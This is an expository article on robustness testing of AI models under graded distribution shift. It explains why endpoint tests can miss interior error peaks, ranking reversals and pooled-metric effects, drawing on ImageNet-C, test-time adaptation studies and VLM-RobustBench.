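# Failures that appear only at intermediate stress levels when AI systems are tested under graded shift

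## Graded shift, severity levels and response curves

Robustness testing measures how an AI system performs on inputs that differ from the data its developers used to build it. Many such tests use only two settings. Suppose a team trains a classifier to name the object in a photograph, and it gets 5% wrong on clear photographs and 60% wrong on very noisy ones. Most of the pictures it will process in use come from phone cameras in ordinary indoor light, so they carry a little noise. The team hasn't tested any pictures like these, but assumes that the error rate on them is between 5% and 60%, probably close to 5%.

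The error rate on slightly noisy pictures will often fall between the rates at the two ends of the noise range, as the team assumed, but it can also be higher than both. Even when it falls between them, slightly noisy pictures can cause other problems. For example, the classifier may give wrong answers that no alarm catches, or a choice between two classifiers may come out differently than it does at the ends.

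A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in testing or use. The *stress level*, also called severity, degree or dose, is the setting of an ordered variable that controls the strength of a disturbance, such as the amount of noise in a picture. A *response curve* plots a measured outcome, such as the error rate, against the stress level. An *endpoint test* covers only the lowest and highest stress levels, usually clean and severe. A *graded test* covers several ordered levels, with results reported for each. A response curve is *monotone* if it never reverses direction, so that each increase in stress leaves the outcome the same or worse.

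Severity levels only need to be in order. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) allow any numbers that rank the test sets from mild to strong shift. Level 4 is then a stronger shift than level 2, but it can't be described as twice as strong.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The standard example of graded levels in image recognition is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that damage the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes, in 15 ways. The damage comes in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each program has five severity settings, which makes 75 damaged versions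 of the test set. They wanted several severities because the same kind of noise can be harmless or ruinous depending on the amount, and they describe their range as running "from negligible to pulverizing". Networks under test are not supposed to train on the damaged pictures.

They then boiled the 75 error rates down to one number. For a corruption type c, write E(s,c) for the share of pictures that the network gets wrong at severity s, and A(s,c) for the same share for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. The corruption error is

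CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + E(3,c) + E(4,c) + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + A(3,c) + A(4,c) + A(5,c)]

and the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), as a percentage. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others: fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does, and without a yardstick the hard corruptions would swamp the easy ones. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7, with values running from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur.

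A network can get a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error at every severity before summing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer errors overall, but corruption increases its error slightly more than it increases AlexNet's.

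Neither version preserves the order of the severities, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose one network gets 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the pictures wrong at severities 1 to 5, and another gets 10, 50, 40, 30 and 20% wrong. Both totals are 150, so both networks receive the same corruption error, whatever AlexNet's error rates are. The score doesn't show that the first network degrades steadily, while the second fails on half the pictures at severity 2 and then recovers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also reports a plain average of the error rates, not scaled by AlexNet's, but that average has the same problem because it weights the five severities equally.

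Anyone who runs a network on ImageNet-C has all 75 error rates and can plot 15 response curves from them. The detail about individual severity levels is lost only when the results are reported.

Weighting all severities equally also means assuming that they occur equally often. Drenkow and Unberath (2023) object to this assumption in *RobustCLEVR*. They tested six models that split a computer-drawn scene into its objects, scoring each by how well its regions overlapped the true ones (100 is perfect). For each corruption, they drew the severities once uniformly and once non-uniformly. One model, SPAIR, scored about 73 on clean scenes. Under lens distortion, it scored 39.6 with uniform severities and 23.6 with non-uniform ones. The 16-point gap comes from the different mix of mild and strong distortion.

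Averages can also hide a failure in real data. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, used CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark with small images and ten classes. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, their unmodified network's accuracy at severities 1 to 5 was 86.90, 81.34, 74.92, 67.64 and 56.49%. This response curve is monotone and fairly gentle. A straight line between the first and last values would give 71.7% at severity 3, about three points too low.

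The study mainly examined test-time adaptation, in which a trained network adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it meets in use. One such method, TENT, raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 points across the 75 conditions, but all three methods in the study made the network worse in six or seven of them. Those conditions were mild: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and the lowest settings of fog, contrast and defocus blur. Even at severity 1, an average over all corruptions would hide this harm, since TENT gained about four points there, so it is visible only in the results for each corruption at each level.

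### The assumption that higher severity means greater difficulty

People who use severity levels assume, but seldom state, that a higher setting makes the task harder. This requires both that a higher setting damages the image more and that greater damage causes more errors.

Drenkow and Unberath do write out the first step. Let c(x; γ) be picture x after a corruption with strength γ, and let m measure how similar two pictures are. Their condition is that whenever γ₁ > γ₂,

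m(x, c(x; γ₁)) < m(x, c(x; γ₂)),

and that at strength zero the picture is unchanged. So a stronger setting always leaves less of the original. Nothing in the condition mentions a model, though, and so it places no limit on what a model's errors may do as γ rises.

Benchmark builders can check the first step before testing any model. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) did this in *AegisBench* for aerial photographs of search-and-rescue scenes, which they altered to imitate smoke, dust, flood water, darkness and other disaster conditions at three severities each. Every corruption had to change some measured property of the image in a fixed direction. For low light the property was average brightness, which fell from 0.2355 to 0.1533 to 0.1175 over the three severities. Eight of the nine corruptions passed. For the ninth, rain, they found no usable measure and relied on the settings of the program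 that draws the streaks.

The same study illustrates why this doesn't settle the second step. At the top severity, the smoke and dust pictures had almost the same contrast, 0.0475 and 0.0489. Yet on one of the two datasets, the YOLOv11 detector found 39% of the people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust. This compares two corruptions, so it leaves open whether difficulty rises steadily within each. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested the assumption that it does, known there as "severity monotonicity", on models that answer questions about pictures. Counting reversals of any size, it found the assumption violated in 30.2% of cases on one question set and 56.1% on another.

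In choosing which results to report, research on test-time adaptation relies on the assumption that a method which helps under severe shift at least does no harm under mild shift. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives its ImageNet-C results at severity 5 and cites earlier work as the reason. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) evaluates everything at severity 5, and the main ImageNet-C table in *IMSE* (2026) does the same. This choice has a sensible motive, since adaptation has the most to gain where the unmodified network is weakest. But such a table is evidence about mild shift only if the assumption holds, and Guha Majumdar and Saha's results go against it. TENT gained 24.93 points at severity 5, and every harmed condition was at severity 3 or below. They attribute the harm to there being almost no shift to correct, so a clean test might well have caught the problem,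 whereas a test at severity 5 alone could not.

Severity numbers are also not comparable across corruptions. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, drops visibly from severity 3 onward under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 onward under shot noise. *SwordBench* omits severity 5 because it alters the pictures too drastically. The severe end of an endpoint test therefore depends partly on the tester's judgment.

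### Four things that "only at intermediate levels" can mean

The claim that a failure appears only at intermediate levels can mean any of four things. The table gives an invented example of each, with a plain threshold in the last row for contrast. All numbers are percentages of test cases.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior peak: errors | 5 | 12 | 30 | 22 | 15 |
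| Undetected error: all errors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Undetected error: errors that nothing flags | 2 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Interaction: errors on uncompressed pictures | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Interaction: errors on compressed pictures | 5 | 12 | 45 | 70 | 90 |
| Ranking reversal: errors of model A | 4 | 12 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| Ranking reversal: errors of model B | 6 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Plain threshold: errors | 5 | 6 | 60 | 88 | 95 |

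An *interior peak* is a failure rate that is higher at some intermediate level than at both ends of the tested range. For example, if a system fails on 5% of cases at the lowest level, 30% at level 2 and 15% at the highest level, testing only the two ends would make it look robust.

An *undetected error* is a wrong output that no confidence threshold, detector or fallback flags. In the sketch, the system makes more errors at each higher stress level, but under severe stress the alarm flags nearly all of them. Undetected errors are most common at level 2.

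An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Compression adds 25 points of error at level 2 and nothing at either end, so a team that tested only the endpoints would conclude that compression is harmless. Clean pictures contain much more signal than the classifier needs, and under severe noise it already fails so often that compression can hardly make things worse.

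A *ranking reversal* occurs when a change in stress level changes which of two models performs better. For example, model A may perform better at the lowest and highest of five stress levels and model B at the three between them, even though both curves are monotone. Li and colleagues warn more generally that a model ahead at one degree of shift may be behind at another.

The four categories overlap somewhat. Unflagged errors form their own interior peak, so whether a system has a peak depends on which outcome is plotted. Separating the categories is still useful because a tester who measures only one model's total error rate can find an interior peak in that rate but will miss the other three categories, however many severity levels they test.

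### A threshold is not an interior peak

In the last row of the table, the error rate jumps from 6% to 60% at level 2 and does not fall again at higher levels, so the severe test also shows the failure clearly. This is the case that people most easily mistake for a failure that appears only at intermediate stress levels.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani dimmed drone pictures by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light, and measured recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds. On one dataset, the recall of a detector called Faster R-CNN fell from 0.879 on clean pictures to 0.419, 0.077 and 0.000. An endpoint test would give only 0.879 and 0.000. From those two numbers, a reader could tell that the detector is unsuitable for use at night, but not whether it stops working at early dusk or only when the light has nearly gone.

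That gap matters when choosing a system. On the second dataset, Faster R-CNN and another detector, RT-DETR, score similarly on clean pictures (0.745 and 0.792), and both score zero at the darkest setting. But after the mildest dimming, Faster R-CNN still finds 45% of the people, while RT-DETR finds none.

The difference between a threshold and an interior peak comes down to what the two ends guarantee. If f(s) is the error rate at stress level s, and the curve is monotone from clean (0) to severe (S), then

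f(0) ≤ f(s) ≤ f(S)

for every level in between. A threshold, however steep, stays inside these bounds. They may be too wide to be of use, as with a recall somewhere between 0.879 and zero, but they are true. An interior peak breaks the upper one. A team that has measured 15% at the severe end and plans for at most 15% will meet 30% in use, and its own test gave it no reason to expect that.

Because the severity levels are only ordered, the spacing between them is arbitrary, and changing it can turn a cliff in the response curve into a gentle slope. An interior peak survives any change in spacing because the order of the levels stays the same. A claim that a system fails "suddenly" therefore needs a stress variable with meaningful units, such as stops of exposure, while a claim that it fails worst in the middle needs only the order.

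## When testing the two ends of the range is enough

People who run an endpoint test measure the two ends of a response curve and infer what happens between them. They may infer that the highest error rate is at one end, that a model which is better at both ends is better throughout, or that a factor which makes no difference at either end makes none in between. Each inference needs a premise about the shape of the curves, and some of these premises are much stronger than others. All three inferences hold when the test data are a mixture of clean and shifted cases, the model is fixed, and the metric scores each case on its own.

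### The worst case lies at one end

The conclusion is that the error rate f(s) never exceeds the larger of its two end values, f(0) and f(S). The usual premise behind it is that f is *quasi-convex*: on any stretch of the range from a to b,

f(s) ≤ max{f(a), f(b)} for every s between a and b.

A quasi-convex curve may fall and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall. Monotone risk is a special case because if the error rate never drops as stress increases, then f(s) ≤ f(b), and f(b) is the larger of the two end values.

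A quasi-convex error curve need not be monotone. Suppose a classifier's error rates are 40, 10, 5, 12 and 50% as pictures go from badly underexposed to badly overexposed. The error rate falls and then rises, so the worst case, 50%, is still at one end. But both ends are severe, so testing only the ends wouldn't measure how well the classifier does on ordinary pictures.

Quasi-convexity is a stricter condition than an endpoint test requires. With error rates of 5, 12, 8 and 15%, an endpoint test finds the highest rate because it is at one end, but the rates aren't quasi-convex because 12 is higher than both of its neighbours. If a team later narrowed the range to the first three levels and tested only the ends, it would measure 5% and 8% and miss the 12%.

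Quasi-convexity depends only on the order of the levels, so it suits severity scales with arbitrary spacing. Ordinary convexity is stronger and implies quasi-convexity. If s lies a fraction α of the way from a to b, a convex curve satisfies f(s) ≤ (1 − α)f(a) + αf(b), and this weighted average can't exceed the larger of f(a) and f(b). *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the many-dimensional version of this step to replace searching a whole region of possible conditions with checking only its corners. This works because the loss there is convex by assumption, but nobody trains an image classifier in a way that makes its error rate convex, or even quasi-convex, in the amount of noise.

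Endpoint results can't support the assumption of quasi-convexity, because the same two values fit a steady climb and a peak in between equally well. One extra test in the middle can refute the assumption but can't establish it.

### One model is better throughout, or a factor never matters

Let D(s) be model A's error rate minus model B's, so that A is better wherever D is negative. If D is quasi-convex and negative at both ends, it is negative everywhere. But this is a premise about the difference between two curves, and knowing that each curve is well behaved doesn't supply it. Here are two invented monotone curves, in percentages of wrong answers:

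| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| Model B | 5 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 |

The models have identical values at both ends but differ by 62 points at level 2. Monotonicity guarantees only that each value lies between 5 and 80, so the models could differ by up to 75 points in either direction. If B's end values were lowered to 4 and 79, B would win both endpoint tests even though A would still be far better at every level between.

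The conclusion that a factor never matters can be wrong in the same way, as it was for image compression in the earlier table of invented examples.

If the effect of compression is quasi-convex in stress and zero at both ends, compression can't do harm in between, but it could still help. To conclude that it has no effect anywhere in the range, a tester has to make the stronger assumption that the effect is monotone, because a monotone curve that starts and ends at zero must stay at zero. The two zeros may also be weak evidence, since a score near its floor or ceiling has little room to show an effect.

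### Mixtures of clean and shifted cases

All three conclusions hold without any assumption about the model's behaviour when the stress variable is the *share* of shifted cases. Suppose a fraction λ of the pictures that reach a classifier come from cameras with a faulty sensor, and the rest come from good cameras. If P₀ is the distribution of good pictures with their labels and P₁ that of faulty ones, the data follow

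P(λ) = (1 − λ)P₀ + λP₁.

Let h be a fixed model and ℓ(h(x), y) its loss on picture x with correct label y, a number that depends on that one case alone. For the error rate, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss R(λ) is an average over all cases, so it splits into a part from good pictures and a part from faulty ones:

R(λ) = (1 − λ)R(0) + λR(1).

When a test set mixes good and faulty pictures, a classifier's error rate changes in a straight line with the share of faulty ones, λ. A classifier that gets 5% of good pictures and 60% of faulty ones wrong will get 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 21.5% wrong at λ = 0.3. Testing the two ends therefore gives the error rate at every mix, and a test at λ = 0.3 would only check the arithmetic. The difference between two straight lines is also a straight line, so a model that leads at both ends leads at every mix, and a factor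 with no effect at either end has none in between.

By the same reasoning, when there are more than two groups of data, the worst mix contains only one of them. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) describes this as the basis of Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group, and warns that the argument doesn't apply to losses that are a ratio of two averages.

Precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, is such a ratio. Suppose that on 1,000 good pictures, detector A raises 10 alarms, 9 of them correct, while detector B raises 100, 80 of them correct. On 1,000 faulty pictures, A raises 100 alarms, 30 of them correct, and B raises 10, 2 of them correct. A has the higher precision at both ends, 90% against 80% and 30% against 20%. When the two sets are pooled, however, A is right in 39 of 110 alarms (35%) and B in 82 of 110 (75%). Statisticians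 call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Each detector's precision moves in one direction as the mix changes, so its worst case remains at an end, but comparing the detectors' precision at the ends doesn't show which is more precise on a mix.

### A pooled metric that fails only in the mixture

For some metrics, even the worst case is in the middle of the range. Many detectors give each case a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which the detector flags a case as positive. The *ROC curve* plots the share of actual positives above the threshold against the share of actual negatives above it, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

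AUC is calculated from pairs of cases. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) point out in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* that averaging the AUCs of separate groups doesn't give the AUC of the whole, because pooling the groups also creates pairs of cases from different groups.

Take two groups, each half positive and half negative. In group 0 the negatives score 0.1 and the positives 0.4. In group 1 the negatives score 0.6 and the positives 0.9. If group 1 makes up a share λ of the data, there are four kinds of pair:

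| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | Scores | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | (1 − λ)² | 0.4 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | λ² | 0.9 and 0.6 | Yes |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | λ(1 − λ) | 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Group 0 | Group 1 | λ(1 − λ) | 0.4 and 0.6 | No |

Adding up the correct rows gives

AUC = 1 − λ(1 − λ).

The AUC is 1 at both ends and 0.75 at λ = 0.5, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from zero at the ends to 25% in the middle. This is an interior peak, even though no individual score has changed. A per-case metric does not detect it. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a case's score and its label of 0 or 1, is 0.185 in each group, so it is 0.185 at every mix.

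The same peak appears when someone picks the best threshold for each mix. A threshold of 0.25 sorts group 0 perfectly, and 0.75 sorts group 1 perfectly, but in an even mix every threshold gets at least 25% of the cases wrong.

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) derive a general version of this example. A score that is perfect inside every group but ranks cases almost entirely by group has an AUC of 1/2 + 1/(2K) in an equal mix of K groups. They compare it with a second score whose AUC is 17/24 (about 0.71) in every mix. With three groups, the first score has the higher AUC in each group alone (1.0) and in every mix of two groups (at least 0.75), but the lower AUC in the equal mix of all three (0.67). So a tester comparing pooled AUCs can miss a reversal even after checking every pair of groups in every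 proportion.

They also give an exact condition for two groups. Assume equal class balance, let a and b be score A's lead over score B within the two groups, and let c be its average lead on the two kinds of cross-group pair. A is at least as good as B at every mix exactly when a and b are not negative and

c ≥ −√(ab).

A tester can compute c from the endpoint data by pairing positives from one end with negatives from the other, without running any intermediate mix. This requires keeping the individual scores, because the two endpoint AUCs alone are not enough to compute c.

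The problem also occurs in real scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question sets. In 66 of 239 comparisons where one method beat another on every set, some mix of the sets reversed the order. Converting each set's scores to a common rank scale removed all 66 reversals. The count also depends on how answers are marked. Of 62 such reversals in one half of the data, only 13 recurred in the other half under all three definitions of a correct answer.

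### Systems that adapt to each batch

The straight line also needs the model to treat a case the same way whatever else is in the data. Test-time adaptation breaks this condition. A common form works through *batch normalization*, a step inside many networks that subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Normally the mean and standard deviation are frozen after training. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recompute them on each batch of test inputs, so the answer for one picture depends on the others in its batch. The expected loss becomes

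R(λ) = (1 − λ)R₀(λ) + λR₁(λ),

where R₀(λ) is the loss on good pictures in batches with a share λ of faulty ones, and R₁(λ) is the loss on the faulty ones. The two end values no longer determine this curve.

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) includes a small example in which a change in class proportions alone makes adaptation harmful. A classifier uses one feature, which centres on 2 for positives and −2 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1. It labels everything above zero positive and gets about 2% wrong. If negatives then make up seven eighths of the data, the feature's overall mean drops from 0 to −1.5. A system that shifts this mean back to zero moves the centre of the negatives from −2 to −0.5, and about 31% of them are misclassified, compared with about 2% without the shift.

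The example can also produce an error peak inside the range. Suppose the classes are equal again and a faulty sensor adds 8 to the feature. When every picture in a batch is faulty, subtracting the batch mean removes the fault completely, and the adapting system gets 2% wrong, just as it does on good pictures. When half the pictures are faulty, the batch mean is 4. Subtracting it moves the positives among the good pictures to −2 and the negatives among the faulty ones to 2, so nearly all of both groups are misclassified and the total error is 49%. A classifier that doesn't adapt gets 2%, 26% and 50% wrong when none, half and all of the pictures are faulty. A test of only the two ends would favour adaptation, which ties when no pictures are faulty and wins by 48 points when all are, but adaptation does 23 points worse on the even mix.

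The mix of corruptions in a batch also affects real networks, though less dramatically. When Burns and Steinhardt adapted a ResNet-50 to each ImageNet-C corruption separately, its average accuracy rose from 38.1% to 46.9%. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead filled each batch of 64 pictures with a mixture of all 15 corruptions at severity 5. Adapting by recomputing the batch statistics then gave an accuracy of 18.72%, against 25.64% for the unmodified network. When they distributed the same corruptions over batches in two other ways, the adapting network's accuracy rose to about 23%, while the unmodified network's stayed within 0.3 points of its first result, as expected if each answer depends on one picture. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the adapting network was still more accurate than the unmodified one in fully mixed batches, at 61.96% against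 57.39%.

*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes that earlier tests on a related task, adapting networks on data containing out-of-distribution inputs, fixed the share of such inputs at 50%. It compared shares of 25, 50 and 75% and found the methods highly sensitive to the share.

### Disturbing every input more strongly

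Most severity scales don't change the proportions of different cases. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) distinguish sub-population shifts, which change how often each case occurs, from data corruptions, which change the cases themselves. Raising the noise from severity 2 to severity 3 is a corruption because it alters every picture.

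A mixture of clear and very noisy pictures contains no slightly noisy ones. The error rate on slightly noisy pictures therefore can't be found by averaging the error rates at the two ends, however much data is collected there. If c(x; s) is picture x at severity s, the error rate is the average of ℓ(h(c(x; s)), y). The severity is now part of the network's input, and the network can respond to it in any way. Two deployments that both count as "moderate noise" can thus differ completely. If 30% of the pictures are ruined and the rest are clear, the endpoint results predict the error rate exactly, but if every picture is a little grainy, they predict it only with a further assumption such as quasi-convexity.

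The mixture result is still useful for a severity scale once a tester has measured the error rate at each level. A fixed model's error rate in use is the average of its error rates at each level, weighted by how often each level occurs. In the earlier table's example of an interior peak, the model makes errors on 5% of clean pictures and 30% of level 2 pictures. A site that received equal numbers of both would see 17.5% errors, more than at either end of the range. The highest possible error rate, 30%, would occur at a site that received only level 2 pictures.

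### Cost, safety margins and pass marks

The most obvious advantage of testing only the endpoints is that it takes fewer tests. Nado and colleagues used 19 corruptions at five levels each, or 95 test sets, while the clean set plus the top level of each corruption would make 20. The saving grows when a study also varies something else. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran their main comparison on all 75 conditions, but when they varied the batch size, they kept only six corruptions and severities 3 and 5. With three methods and three batch sizes, that left 108 combinations instead of 675. However, adaptation had done harm only at the milder severities, and the follow-up omitted the two mildest, so it can't show whether a different batch size would have prevented most of that harm.

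Labelled test cases are often scarcer than computing time. With an error rate near 15%, splitting 1,000 cases evenly between two stress levels gives each estimate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Splitting them across five levels raises that to 2.5 points, which makes it more likely that noise will look like a rise in errors at an intermediate level.

Convention is another reason to test fewer levels. Jiang and colleagues and *MixTTA* (2026) both follow the usual practice in test-time adaptation research and report their ImageNet-C results at severity 5. A shared setting lets readers compare results from different papers without rerunning anything. A paper that spread its testing budget over five levels might not be comparable with earlier papers at any of them.

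An engineer who expects moderate noise in use can also build in a safety margin by testing at a much higher level and requiring an acceptable error rate even there. If the error rate never falls as noise increases, passing this test covers every milder condition, including those nobody thought to list. A regulator or customer can set a single pass mark, and the supplier can't argue afterwards about which levels should have counted.

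A system that gets 60% wrong at the severe end is unfit for severe conditions, and that conclusion requires no assumption about how it performs at other levels. An assumption is needed only when a pass at the two ends is taken to mean that the system would also pass at the levels between them, so it deserves the most scrutiny when the severe result looks good.

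## Failure rates that peak inside the tested range

A failure rate can peak in the middle of a range when raising the stress level causes some failures and prevents others. Suppose a camera identifies people at a doorway, and a lamp beside it brightens automatically as daylight fades. Without the lamp, the system would misidentify 10% of people at noon, 40% at early dusk, 60% at late dusk and 70% at midnight. The lamp prevents none of the errors at noon, a tenth at early dusk, half at late dusk and four fifths at midnight. That leaves error rates of 10%, 36%, 30% and 14%. Testing only at noon and midnight would miss the peak at early dusk.

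If a(s) is the error rate that the disturbance alone would cause at stress level s, and r(s) is the share of those errors that the second process removes, the remaining error rate is

f(s) = a(s) × (1 − r(s)).

Both a and r can rise at every step while f rises and then falls. f rises as long as a grows by a larger factor than 1 − r shrinks. From noon to early dusk, a quadruples while 1 − r drops only from 1 to 0.9, so f rises. From early to late dusk, a grows by half, but 1 − r drops from 0.9 to 0.5, so f falls.

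The batch-adapting classifier in the previous section did worst on an even mix for a similar reason. As the share of faulty pictures rose, the classifier had more pictures to correct, but the batch mean also moved closer to the correction they needed.

### Glass blur in VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues found a peak of this shape in vision-language models, which give text answers to written questions about pictures. Their benchmark, VLM-RobustBench, has 42 corruptions at low, mid and high severity, plus seven changes with no severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down. They tested 11 models from four families. The main results come from the nine that answered directly. The other two were "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

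Of the multiple-choice questions, 869 came from MMBench and are mostly about what the picture shows. The other 532 came from MMMU-Pro, which covers professional-level subject knowledge and depends less on the picture. Removing the pictures lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

The table gives the accuracy that two model families lost on MMBench compared with clean pictures, in percentage points.

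| | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur: Qwen3-VL | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Glass blur: InternVL3.5 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Solarization: Qwen3-VL | 5.47 | 5.00 | 9.03 |
| Solarization: InternVL3.5 | 6.88 | 6.68 | 12.93 |
| Upsampling: Qwen3-VL | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 |
| Upsampling: InternVL3.5 | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |

Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, did the most harm at low severity and the least at high severity. A test on only clean and severely blurred pictures would therefore understate the worst loss by almost three points in both families. Solarization, which inverts the bright tones of a picture, also did slightly less harm at mid than at low severity, but it did by far the most harm at high severity, so its peak is not inside the tested range.

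The glass blur pattern is fairly consistent across models. On MMBench, eight of the nine main models lost more accuracy at low severity than at mid severity, and on MMMU-Pro all nine did. The exception on MMBench was Molmo2-8B, which lost 6.3 points at low severity and 6.7 at mid severity. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because every model received the same blurred images and questions.

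An endpoint test would also mislead a developer deciding what to fix first. At high severity, pixelation lowered the Qwen3-VL family's scores by 6.06 points and shot noise by 5.12, both more than glass blur. At low severity, they lowered scores by only 0.16 and 0.55 points, while glass blur lowered them by 6.96. If users mostly send mildly damaged pictures, glass blur is the more urgent problem.

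### Why a wider blur might do less harm

The only glass blur parameter that varies in the benchmark's list of settings is the blur width, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3. But the corruption may do more than blur. VLM-RobustBench takes it from ImageNet-C, where Hendrycks and Dietterich call it frosted glass blur. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) adapts the same corruption for images of handwritten digits and describes it as locally shuffling pixels.

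Opposing effects could explain the peak if the VLM-RobustBench version also shuffles pixels, and by the same distance at every severity. The shuffling would break up edges and small details, and a wider blur would then smooth over some of the damage by averaging the displaced pixels with their neighbours. This is an inference, since the list of settings doesn't mention shuffling.

If this explanation is right, the severity scale is in the wrong order. Pictures labelled "low" could be further from the originals than those labelled "high", and the models would do worst on the most damaged pictures. The scale would also lack a proper zero, because setting the blur width to zero would leave a shuffled picture instead of a clean one. Checking Drenkow and Unberath's condition, that a stronger setting must always leave less of the original, would reveal both problems before anyone ran a model.

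Saxena and colleagues suggest a different cause for the damage. Most vision-language models cut a picture into small square patches and process each patch as a unit, so rearranging pixels inside a patch may produce something unlike anything in the training data. This hypothesis could explain the large losses from glass blur, but not why they shrink as the blur widens. A replication could test the smoothing explanation by varying the shuffling distance and the blur width separately.

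### Newly wrong and newly right answers

A loss of accuracy is the difference between two flows. Some questions that a model answered correctly on clean pictures become wrong, and some that it answered wrongly become right. Saxena and colleagues report both flows, averaged over models and corruptions, as percentages of all questions:

| | Newly wrong | Newly right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.79 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
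| MMBench, mid | 3.37 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| MMBench, high | 6.33 | 1.78 | 4.55 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.42 |
| MMMU-Pro, mid | 3.20 | 2.31 | 0.89 |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.47 | 2.82 | 1.65 |

At low severity on MMMU-Pro, almost 4% of answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but accuracy falls by only 0.42 points. Both kinds of change become more common as severity increases, and the net loss can peak at an intermediate severity as a result. Suppose newly wrong answers make up 4, 10 and 12% of questions at three increasing severities, and newly right answers make up 1, 2 and 8%. The net loss is then 3, 8 and 4 points, so it peaks in the middle even though more of the originally correct answers become wrong at each step. A user who relied on those answers would see no recovery at the highest severity.

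Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measured the same flows in 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities. Across all combinations, 12.04% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.82% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by 7.2 points, although nearly 17% of answers changed between right and wrong. The researchers chose their 849 questions because corruption changed small test models' answers to them, so these percentages would be lower for ordinary questions.

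They also followed each question through all five severities, which gave 209,703 sequences of answers. They call it a transient loss when a model answers correctly on the clean picture, incorrectly at some severity, and correctly again at a higher one. This is an interior peak for a single question. Average accuracy can decline steadily even when many questions have transient losses, because the model fails and recovers at different severities on different questions.

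Sui and colleagues examined the models' confidence as well as which option they chose, using a score that combines confidence and correctness. As severity rose, the score improved on questions the models had originally answered wrong but worsened by a larger amount on those they had originally answered right. The researchers therefore interpreted the improvement as a sign of instability rather than reliable correction.

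### The standard error of a step between two levels

The evidence for a peak is a difference between two measured accuracies, and that difference may be due to chance. Saxena and colleagues argue that their reversals "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance" because they fixed the random seeds. With fixed seeds, the program damages each picture the same way every time, so repeating the run should give the same numbers. But the questions are a random sample of about 20% of each full set, and a different sample would have given different accuracies.

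The size of this sampling error depends on how many answers change between the two levels. For each question, let X be 1 if the model is right at the first level and wrong at the second, −1 if it is wrong and then right, and 0 if nothing changes. The average of X is the difference in accuracy, δ. The average of X² is the share of questions whose correctness changes, d. The variance of X is therefore d − δ², and with n questions the standard error of the difference is

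SE = √((d − δ²) / n).

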